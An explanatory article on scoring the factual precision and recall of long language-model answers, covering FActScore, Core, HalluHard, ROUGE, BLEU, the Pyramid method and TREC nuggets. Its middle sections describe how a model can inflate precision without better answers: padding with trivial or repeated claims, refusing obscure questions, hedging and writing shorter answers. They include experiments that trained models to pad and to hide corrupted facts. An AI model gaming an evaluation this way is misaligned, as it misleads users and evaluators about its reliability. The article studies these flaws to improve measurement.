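# Factual Precision and Factual Recall in Scoring Long AI Answers

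## What do precision and recall mean for the facts in a long answer?

Factual precision and factual recall are two scores for the long, free-form answers written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Factual precision is the share of an answer's statements that trusted evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts needed for a complete answer that the answer includes. Researchers want both scores because a long answer can make false statements or leave out facts the reader needed.

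Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What should I know before I take ibuprofen?" A pharmacist has listed ten facts that belong in a complete answer. Ibuprofen relieves pain, lowers a fever, and is easier on the stomach with food. Adults should stay under a daily limit. Ibuprofen should not be taken with naproxen, another painkiller, and it raises the risk of bleeding for people on blood thinners. The other four facts are warnings for people with stomach ulcers, kidney disease or asthma and for women in the later months of pregnancy.

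Answer A is short. It states that ibuprofen relieves pain, lowers a fever, is easier on the stomach with food, is sold in shops without a prescription, and also comes as a gel. All of that is true, but it leaves out the danger to people with stomach ulcers. Answer B is several paragraphs long and contains a few errors, such as the claim that relief begins in five minutes. But it covers eight of the pharmacist's ten points, including the ulcer warning, and omits only kidney disease and asthma.

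### Claims, evidence and verdicts

To score either answer, a grader first splits it into claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked on their own. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely used precision metric, calls such a claim an "atomic fact". Whole sentences are too coarse to score. In the paper's sample of ChatGPT biographies, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

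A language model usually splits the answer into claims, with instructions to make each one understandable on its own ("Ibuprofen lowers a fever" rather than "It lowers a fever"). It does this fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 such claims from 15 answers by hand. They found that one claim misstated the answer and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

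Deciding how many claims to count is harder, because a text has no fixed number of them. "Ibuprofen relieves pain and fever" could count as one claim or two, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes its score. The splitter can also change what a statement says. If it corrects a wrong birth date when listing the claims, the score goes up even though the answer still gives the reader the wrong date.

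The grader then compares each claim with a knowledge source, the set of documents the evaluation relies on, such as Wikipedia or the results of a web search. It labels the claim supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence does not settle it. Only supported claims count towards precision. "Supported" is a narrower idea than "true", and Min and colleagues chose it because they held that truthfulness should depend on a source that end users trust.

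This has a large effect on the scores. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that claims the evidence did not settle were the largest group every time, well ahead of claims it contradicted. On biographies, it gave GPT-4o-mini a precision score of 13.3%. Three years earlier, Min and colleagues had given an older ChatGPT 58.3% on the same set of 183 people, using human graders who could consult all of English Wikipedia. The graders in the two studies probably had very different amounts of evidence, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than the newer model being four times worse.

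Human graders are slow and expensive, so most evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that checks a claim against the evidence and gives the verdict. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared these judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of 102 claims and with another on 95.0% of 101. GPT-5.2 was stricter and rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it treated borderline wording as overstatement. Changing the judge can therefore move a precision score by several points even if the answer stays the same.

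Measuring recall requires a second list, made up of reference facts. A reference fact is one piece of information that a complete answer should contain, such as one of the pharmacist's ten points. The list must be independent of the answer being scored. Jafari and colleagues build theirs automatically by retrieving documents for the question, having a language model extract short facts from them, and merging the duplicates.

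To measure recall, the judge checks whether the answer covers each reference fact, instead of checking the answer's claims against the evidence as it does for precision. Jafari and colleagues instruct their judge to take the reference fact as true and to mark it "covered" only if a careful reader would be confident of it from the answer's claims alone. A fact that only seems plausible from outside knowledge does not count. Several claims together may cover one fact, a rule that *LongRecall* (2025) includes in its formal definition of recall. For example, Answer B never mentions taking ibuprofen with naproxen, but it states in one claim that the two drugs belong to the same class and in another that nobody should combine drugs of that class. Together, these claims entail the pharmacist's point.

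### The formulas

With both lists in hand, the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{covered reference facts}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

The usual way to merge the two into one number is F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

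Answer A makes 5 claims, all supported, and covers 3 of the 10 reference facts. Answer B makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and covers 8 of the reference facts.

| | Claims | Supported claims | Reference facts covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Answer B | 20 | 16 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A ranks first on precision alone, with a perfect score, but F1 reverses the order. An ordinary average would reverse it too, but by a smaller margin, since it gives A 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to get a good F1 by doing well on only one of them. For example, an answer with just one true sentence from the pharmacist's list would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Its ordinary average would be 0.55, but its F1 would be 0.18.

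F1 treats the two scores as equally important, and not every reader does. The general form has a weight, β:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

C. J. van Rijsbergen developed this measure for search systems in the 1970s. In the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, β is how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision. More exactly, it is the ratio of precision to recall at which that user would give up a little of one for an equal gain in the other. Answer A scores 0.35 at β = 2 and 0.68 at β = 0.5. Answer B scores 0.8 at every β because its precision and recall are equal. A overtakes B only when β falls below about 0.35, which describes a reader who cares nearly three times as much about precision as about recall. Some readers do, but someone about to take a pill probably doesn't.

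The reversal also occurs in real systems. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had six models explain strategy decisions in Formula 1 races, where the timing data yield a full list of checkable facts. Among the Portuguese answers, those from grok-4.3 had the highest precision (0.887) but covered less than half of the facts (recall 0.462), so the model ranked last by F1 (0.608). Claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision (0.815) but a recall of 0.844, and ranked first with an F1 of 0.829. It made almost twelve claims per answer, compared with grok's four. However, grok's precision was only 0.001 higher than the runner-up's. In English, grok wrote much fuller answers and had the best F1 of the six, so its terseness was more a trait of the Portuguese answers than of the model.

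A model's overall scores also depend on whether each answer is scored separately and the scores averaged, or the counts from all answers are pooled before dividing. Jafari and colleagues average over answers. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, GPT-4o-mini has a precision of 38.6%, a recall of 42.6% and an F1 of 36.8%. The average F1 can be lower than both other averages because an answer has a low F1 if either its precision or its recall is low. If half the answers have high precision but low recall and the other half have the reverse, every answer has a low F1, even though average precision and average recall both look decent. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026), a paper on extracting battery and electrode data from scientific papers, pools the counts for its overall score, so a paper with many facts affects the score more than a paper with few.

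### From documents to text

Precision and recall come from research on document retrieval, which underlies search engines. *References and further reading*, a set of textbook notes on the field's history, traces the two ideas to Kent and colleagues in 1955, although the word "precision" came into use later. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system retrieved.

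Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents found. Suppose a collection holds 10 relevant documents, and a search returns 20 documents, 8 of them relevant. Precision is 8/20 and recall is 8/10. F1 is therefore twice the number of relevant documents found, divided by the number of documents returned plus the number of relevant documents in the collection, which gives 16/30, or 0.53. In this setting, F1 measures how much the set of documents the user wanted overlaps with the set the search returned.

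Answer B has the same 20, 10 and 8 as the search, but its F1 is 0.8 because the numerator of its precision is 16 supported claims, where the search had 8 relevant documents. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, defines a separate count for each measure. Precision uses the number of claims in the response that the reference answer entails, and recall uses the number of claims in the reference answer that the response entails. These two counts can differ because they count items on different lists.

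In Answer B, nine supported claims state the covered facts, with two for the naproxen fact and one for each of the other seven. The remaining seven supported claims are true statements that the pharmacist never asked for. They still count as successes because the evidence supports them. This is a deeper change from retrieval, where an item counts as a success only if somebody wanted it. The choice of knowledge source can remove this difference. Ru and colleagues check claims against the reference answer, so any statement missing from it counts as incorrect. If the pharmacist's list were the only evidence, Answer A's remarks about shops and gels would count as incorrect, and its precision would fall from 1.0 to 0.6.

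F1 for text thus combines two different kinds of quantity and no longer measures an overlap. It still penalizes answers that score well on only one of them, which is mainly what people use it for. But it now also depends on how the answer is split into claims, whereas a search engine's score involves no such step because documents are already separate. If a different splitter cut the same text of Answer B into 24 supported claims instead of 16 and left the 4 unsupported ones alone, precision would rise to 0.86 and F1 to 0.83.

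Some metrics do use the same numerator for precision and recall. *XQDT* (2026) scores texts that describe a table or database, and labels each unit of data as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. The number of correct units is the numerator for both scores. Extra units lower only precision, omitted units lower only recall, and incorrect units lower both. The scheme needs structured input, so that each piece of the text can be matched to one piece of the data. In an open-ended answer, only some claims can be matched to a reference fact this way. A wrong daily limit for ibuprofen would lower both scores, because the answer would contain a false claim and lack the correct limit. The error about five-minute relief lowers only precision, because the pharmacist's list has no corresponding fact.

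Even when precision and recall have the same numerator, combining them into F1 is a convention. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall*, Piérard, Deliege and Van Droogenbroeck observe that precision and recall often give partly contradictory rankings of systems in ordinary classification tasks, and that a value halfway between them need not produce a meaningful ranking.

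### Deciding what belongs in an answer

Measuring precision requires only the answer and some evidence. For recall, somebody also has to decide what the answer should have included, and Jafari and colleagues note that this depends on the question, the level of detail the person asked for, and what the person needs to know. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this problem in one task by giving the model a list of claims and requiring it to use them all. For open questions, the same paper repeats an earlier judgement that an exhaustive list is usually impossible, which is why some metrics use a target number of true claims instead (F1@K). Santillana describes the racing list as complete, which is true relative to the timing data, but Santillana also chose which kinds of fact to include, such as pit laps, tyre changes and finishing positions.

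Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are accurate: Mary was queen from 1553, her father annulled his marriage to her mother, she lost her place in the line of succession, and her half-brother took the throne. But the biography leaves out how she regained her place and became queen. This omission doesn't lower its precision, and it lowers its recall only if the list of facts used to measure recall includes the missing point.

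Retrieval researchers ran into this difficulty as early as 1953, when two teams judged which documents were relevant to a set of 98 questions. They agreed on 1,390 documents and disagreed on another 1,577, and never resolved the disagreements.

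## Why do most factuality metrics measure only precision?

A precision metric doesn't have to settle disagreements of that kind, because it checks only the claims in the answer. This is the main reason precision came first and is still the more common score. The best-known precision metric is FActScore, from Min and colleagues, and later benchmarks reuse most of its steps.

### How FActScore works

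Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to span nationalities and levels of fame. The systems were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. The researchers excluded refusals. InstructGPT split the remaining biographies into claims, and human annotators corrected the split. A second group of annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. "Not supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts.

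The score of one biography is its precision, and the score of a model is the average over the biographies it wrote:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\big[f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of requests, $\mathcal{M}_x$ is the model's reply to request $x$, $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of claims in reply $y$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the knowledge source. The term in the sum equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, so irrelevant claims lower the score. The condition "$\mathcal{M}_x$ responds" excludes refusals from the average instead of counting them as zero.

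The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the information in the source neither conflicts nor overlaps. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting the first and third assumptions, because facts such as a birthplace are not matters of opinion and Wikipedia is mostly consistent. The second assumption is harder to defend, since it gives the claim that Mary I became queen no more weight than any other claim about her.

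Even the first assumption does not always hold in practice. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 PerplexityAI claims that had been labeled unsupported. Five were subjective, and three were annotator mistakes. Another seven could be judged unsupported only by reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because it didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true, such as an actor's donations to charity.

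The results are historical, since all three systems date from 2022 or 2023. The last column below, which is not part of FActScore, gives the score each system would get if every refusal counted as zero.

| | Requests answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | With refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

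ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. Counting those refusals as zero would cut its lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 points to 7.7, so about half of the lead comes from leaving refusals out of the score. Leaving them out is generous, but a zero would be harsh on honest refusals.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. All three systems were also less accurate later in a biography than at the start. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and because one early mistake can lead to others.

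Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the same team built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. One variant adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures the probability a retrieval-based model assigns to the hidden word. This variant counts a claim as supported only if it passes both tests.

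For each of the three systems, at least one variant of the automated scorer came within two points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Still, automation made precision cheap to measure. Min and colleagues used it to score 6,500 biographies by twelve models and by human writers. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000.

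### Why precision came first

Measuring recall would have required a separate list of expected facts for each of the 183 people. A long Wikipedia page can't serve as that list because it contains far more than a short biography should include. For precision, the same instructions work for people as different as a queen and a footballer, and testing a new model requires no new preparation.

The other reason was that unsupported claims were a more urgent problem than omissions. In 2023, between 29% and 58% of the claims in these biographies were unsupported or irrelevant, and the systems were already on sale to the public. PerplexityAI could search the web, so it could have had a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it got only 71.5%. Its citations didn't help much in identifying unsupported sentences, since 37.6% of those had one, compared with 36.0% of its supported sentences.

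Min and colleagues write that FActScore does not consider recall, that a model may score higher by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts, and that they leave recall to future work. In the meantime, they recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims beside the score. This is easy to do because any evaluation of this type already produces both numbers. Neither number measures recall, since a model can write 40 claims and still miss the important one, but together they show when a model gets a high score by abstaining often or stating few facts.

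### The case for precision alone

Some people would defend precision as the right thing to measure, not just the easy one. Their best argument is that a false statement can do harm that an omission does not. Someone who reads a wrong daily limit for ibuprofen may take too much, while someone whose answer omits the limit knows no less than before and may well check the packet.

False statements are also harder to notice than omissions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for hallucinations (false or ungrounded statements that sound plausible), reports that users have difficulty detecting such errors. Readers can often tell when an answer is thin, and they can ask a follow-up question. Whether an omission matters also depends on who is asking. The warning about pregnancy is essential for one reader and useless to another, while a wrong dose is an error for both.

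The Indian news site Republic World (2025) reported OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. The older o4-mini answered more correctly but got 75% wrong, so its accuracy was at most 25%. A score that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first by at most three percentage points, even though GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to guess. Most people would rather use GPT-5-thinking-mini.

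This argument works for readers who can tell that something is missing and have somewhere else to look. It is much weaker for a person with a stomach ulcer who reads Answer A, which is fluent and entirely true, because nothing in it suggests that a warning is missing.

Omissions can also make the remaining statements misleading. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The criteria in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from that project, are factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, but not completeness. Yet one recurring problem was that, on questions where the UK's four nations have different rules, several models left out the caveats and presented one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere.

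Suppose a chatbot tells a reader in Scotland that patients pay for prescriptions, which is true in England but not in Scotland. A judge using a web page about England as evidence would probably mark the claim as supported. The answer only omits the words "in England", but that omission leaves the reader with a false belief. Omissions and false claims are therefore harder to separate than the argument for precision assumes.

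### Better scores without better answers

The arithmetic of precision explains how a model can raise its score without helping anyone. Take an answer with $n$ claims, of which $s$ are supported, and add one more claim that has probability $p$ of being supported. The expected precision becomes $(s+p)/(n+1)$, and

$$\frac{s+p}{n+1} > \frac{s}{n} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p > \frac{s}{n}.$$

A new claim therefore helps the score only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim, whether or not the reader needs it. Answer B has 16 supported claims out of 20, a precision of 0.80. Suppose the model is 75% sure of the warning about kidney disease, which the answer lacks. Adding it would lower the expected precision to just under 0.80. Adding "ibuprofen is a medicine" instead would raise it to 0.81, and adding twenty such remarks would raise it to 0.90.

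Refusing difficult questions raises the score even more. A model that writes about equal numbers of famous and obscure people, and has ChatGPT's scores of 80% and 16% for them, would have a FActScore of 48%. If it refused every request about an obscure person, its FActScore would rise to 80%, even though the biographies it still wrote would be unchanged. For some users this would be an improvement, because a refusal is better than a biography that is 84% unsupported. But you can't tell from the score whether a model learned more or just refuses more.

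Precision also favors short answers. Accuracy falls in the later parts of a biography, so a model that stops after the opening sentences keeps only its safest claims. Two open models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40% on the automatic version of FActScore, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. That works out to roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims for Alpaca, and 18 supported and 27 unsupported for Vicuna. A reader could reasonably prefer either of these very different biographies.

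The same problem hid nearly all of GPT-4's improvement over ChatGPT in that evaluation. The two models had comparable precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined fewer requests.

A common workaround is a length penalty, which lowers the scores of answers that are too short. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites FActScore as one of the metrics that control for recall this way. The formula Min and colleagues published has no such penalty, so two FActScores are comparable only if both include one or neither does. A length penalty also addresses only brevity. Jiang and colleagues point out that more claims do not always mean better recall, even without duplicates, and they suspected that a model could score well by filling its answers with obvious claims.

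### The padding experiments and Core

Jiang and colleagues' simplest example is a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. To test how far padding can raise scores, they trained models to pad their answers. They first wrote two deliberately bad biographies for each of five people. One was vague and obviously true, and the other repeated easy facts and listed several alternatives wherever the truth was uncertain. They used a language model to produce many more texts in each style, then trained two models to write that way when given an ordinary request for a biography. The models were Mistral 7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker one that OpenAI released in 2019.

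| | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to be repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to be repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

After being trained to write uninformative answers, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral did with ordinary answers. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. Uninformative answers also raised Mistral's score on biographies from 61.7% to 84.8% under SAFE, a metric that checks claims with web searches. The gains were small where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, for example, Mistral's score rose from 83.4% to 83.6% with uninformative answers and to 87.3%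 with repetitive ones.

A second experiment tested whether padding can hide errors. Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from clean answers, had GPT-3.5 make each one false with a probability of one half, and had GPT-4o merge the results back into a text. Then they added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the corrupted texts got higher FActScores than the clean ones. This is more worrying than the first experiment because the padded text looks like a normal biography with some dull sentences, even though roughly half of its original facts are wrong.

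Their remedy, Core, is a filter that sits between splitting the answer and checking the claims. It selects some of the claims, and only those count towards the score. No selected claim may entail another, which removes repeats and paraphrases. A set proportion of the selected claims must also follow from the passages they came from, as a guard against mistakes by the splitter. Among the selections that satisfy these rules, Core picks the one with the highest total weight, where the weight of a claim $c$ is

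$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H).$$

$H$ is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". If those statements make the claim almost certain, $P$ is close to 1 and the weight is close to 0. For example, "Adil Rami joined AC Milan" gets a large weight, and "Adil Rami is a person" gets none. In practice, a small language model estimates the claim's probability given each statement in $H$ separately, and Core uses the lowest of the resulting weights. Core also discards claims that follow directly from the list.

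The weights can also penalize hedging. A model that states both "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would normally get 50%, since one of them must be true. If the splitter also produces the joint claim that the coin lands heads and tails, Core selects that claim instead of the other two, because it is so improbable that it outweighs them combined. It is false, so the score is 0.

In all of the configurations that Jiang and colleagues tried, Core kept the padding models from scoring above Mistral's ordinary answers and corrupted biographies from scoring above clean ones. But it also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because those answers contained a lot of repetition or perhaps because the filter removed good claims. Jiang and colleagues note that Core depends on the quality of the models that judge entailment and probability,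 and that it may not stop every form of gaming.

Core also can't detect missing facts, because it checks only the facts an answer includes. Answer A's five claims about ibuprofen are distinct and reasonably informative, so they would probably all pass the filter, and its precision would still be 1.0. A refusal is still left out of the average. Core does make precision harder to inflate, which matters because developers have already trained models to raise their FActScores.

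### What laboratories and benchmarks report in 2026

Developers now usually publish a hallucination rate instead of precision. If they count by claim, the hallucination rate is 100% minus precision, so a precision of 96% means a hallucination rate of 4%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it published hallucination rates for seven models answering LongFact and FActScore questions without web browsing. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%.

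OpenAI's more recent reports count errors differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, has one hallucination test. It uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error, and how often it repeats the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, but OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for what the responses left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again lists only this test under hallucinations.

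Checking whether a response contains any error favours short answers even more than measuring the share of its claims that are correct. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance, although both have the same expected share of correct claims. However, adding obvious truths doesn't improve the score, because one error still counts against the whole response.

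Astra's launch announcement gave a separate headline hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that this rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and test run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card contained "barely any details" about this evaluation and didn't give the number of test items. Without answer lengths or refusal counts, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement from Sol's 12.2% to Astra's 4.2% came from Astra saying less.

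The closest thing to a coverage figure in the Astra card is its HealthBench score. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against a rubric, a list of checks for each question, so an answer can lose points for leaving something out. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, so OpenAI deducts points for answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. HealthBench and the hallucination test use different questions, so their results can't be combined into an F1.

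Anthropic has published error rates together with rates of not answering, at least for short questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of online notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly in a multilingual test of factual knowledge and was "unsure" about another 55.2%. It therefore answered at most 32.7% correctly. Without the "unsure" rate, the low error rate would suggest that the model knew most of the answers.

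Among benchmarks for long answers, HalluHard discusses this problem most explicitly. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model playing the user follows each with two more questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. The judge looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. At the benchmark's release in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2%, and GPT-5.2-thinking had 38.2%, both with web search. Newer models have since replaced both.

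HalluHard's only headline number is its hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models can inflate precision by making fewer and less informative claims, and they write that claim-based benchmarks typically report recall too. Some do, such as those that use SAFE or VeriScore and estimate recall from the number of supported claims. HalluHard instead checks a random sample of five claims from each response, which Fan and colleagues argue keeps models comparable. The exception is programming, where a single hallucination makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

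The sample saves money and stops long answers from dominating the total, but short, cautious answers keep their advantage. A random sample of five claims has, on average, the same precision as the full answer. All five of Answer A's claims would pass, and on average one of Answer B's five would fail, so Answer A would win, as it does on ordinary precision.

HalluHard's data include an example of what the hallucination rate can miss. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between its lowest setting for reasoning effort (46.2%) and its highest (44.8%). But at the low setting the judge found only 1,184 claims to check out of a possible 1,500, because many responses contained fewer than five. At the high setting it found 1,454. The number of claims that passed therefore rose from about 637 to about 803, an increase of 26%. The true increase may be larger, since the sample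 includes at most five claims per response. The claim count doesn't show whether a lawyer would want the additional claims.

Fan and colleagues measured abstention in a separate experiment with 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts. Models declined to answer more often when an artwork or research paper was invented than when it was real but little known. They also declined much more often on these short questions than in long, open-ended answers. If that holds generally, most of the omissions that a hallucination rate misses in long answers are in answers that look complete, rather than in outright refusals.

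Sometimes a benchmark measures only errors even though a list of expected facts would be unusually easy to write. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on Monperrus's own biography and counted the false statements. Several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made none. Monperrus was well placed to list what the biography should contain, but because the test counted only errors, two safe sentences could score the same as an accurate, full account of a career.

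## Why do other metrics measure only recall?

Monperrus counted false statements and ignored omissions. Researchers who evaluate summaries and search systems have done the opposite for more than twenty years. They list what a good text should contain and count how much of it appears.

Measuring only recall made sense for earlier systems. Most of them copied passages from news articles, so they rarely invented facts, and the evaluations either capped or penalized length, so a system could not score well just by including everything. Language models write their own sentences, often many of them, but many current metrics still count only what is missing.

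### Summaries and translations

The best-known score for automatic summaries is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. The R stands for "recall-oriented". A person writes a reference summary, and ROUGE measures how many of its words, or short sequences of words, also occur in the machine's summary:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{reference sequences of } n \text{ words that the machine's summary contains}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words in the reference summary}}$$

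BLEU, a 2002 score for machine translation, divides by the length of the machine's text instead. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a human translation, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. This is a form of precision, so a single safe phrase could score perfectly. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. If the machine's text has $c$ words and the human translation is longer, with $r$ words, the penalty is $e^{1-r/c}$.

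BLEU's designers didn't use ordinary recall because they compared each translation with several human ones, which express the same meaning in different words. A good translation needs only one of those wordings.

Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with naproxen" and the machine writes "Take ibuprofen with naproxen". The machine's text contains four of the six reference words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.67. Every word sequence in it also occurs in the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score, to 0.61. Both scores are fairly high, even though the machine's advice is the opposite of the reference's.

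Word matching also misses correct statements. *LongRecall* gives the example of an answer that calls the film director Federico Fellini "Il Maestro" and gets no credit for mentioning him. The same answer would get credit for Jean-Luc Godard, although it mentions Godard only as an influence on someone else.

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, compares meanings instead of words. Several people summarize the same documents, and annotators identify the pieces of information in their summaries, matching them even when the wording differs. Each piece's weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

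For example, suppose four pharmacists each summarize a leaflet about ibuprofen. All four mention the risk of bleeding, three mention stomach ulcers, two mention taking it with food, two mention the daily limit, and one mentions the gel. A machine's summary that covers only ulcers and food gets 3 + 2 = 5 points. The original Pyramid score divides this by the maximum for a summary with two pieces of information, which is 4 + 3 = 7, giving 0.71. A later version uses the maximum for a summary with as many pieces as the average human summary. That average is three here, so the maximum is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and the score is 0.56.

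The later version is closer to recall and does not directly penalize errors. If the machine's summary also contained a false statement, its score under the original version would fall to 0.56, because it would be compared with the best three-piece summary. Its score under the later version would stay the same. A false statement still hurt a summary indirectly in the summarization contests of the time, because they limited the length of summaries and the statement took up space that a useful fact could have filled.

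### The TREC definition questions

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces the Pyramid method's pieces of information back to the "nuggets" of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC so that research groups can test their search systems on the same questions. In 2003, TREC included definition questions, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", which systems answered with fragments of news articles.

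Ellen Voorhees of NIST had tested the scoring method in a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers. As Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, an assessor read all the systems' answers to a question and a definition by the person who wrote the question, then listed the facts, or "nuggets", that belonged in a definition. The assessor had to be able to mark each nugget as simply present or absent in an answer. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that no good definition could omit them. Later work calls the others "okay".

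Recall was easy to calculate from this list. Voorhees also wanted to measure precision, because a system could get perfect recall by returning the entire document collection. But calculating precision requires the total number of facts in an answer. In a trial before the pilot, assessors found the facts so difficult to count that this was unworkable.

Voorhees illustrates the problem with a fragment from an answer about the actor Christopher Reeve, which mentions that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*. This could count as one fact or as four or five: he is in a film, it is a remake, ABC made it, and it airs on Sunday. An assessor who writes a list of nuggets decides once how finely to divide the facts, then looks for those facts in every answer. To count everything in an answer, the assessor would have to make that decision again for every fragment, including the irrelevant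 ones. Min and colleagues later used a language model for most of this work.

Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget in an answer, vital or not, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance has a precision of 1, and the precision of a longer answer is its allowance divided by its length:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets found}}{\text{all vital nuggets}} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{100 \times \text{all nuggets found}}{\text{length}}\right)$$

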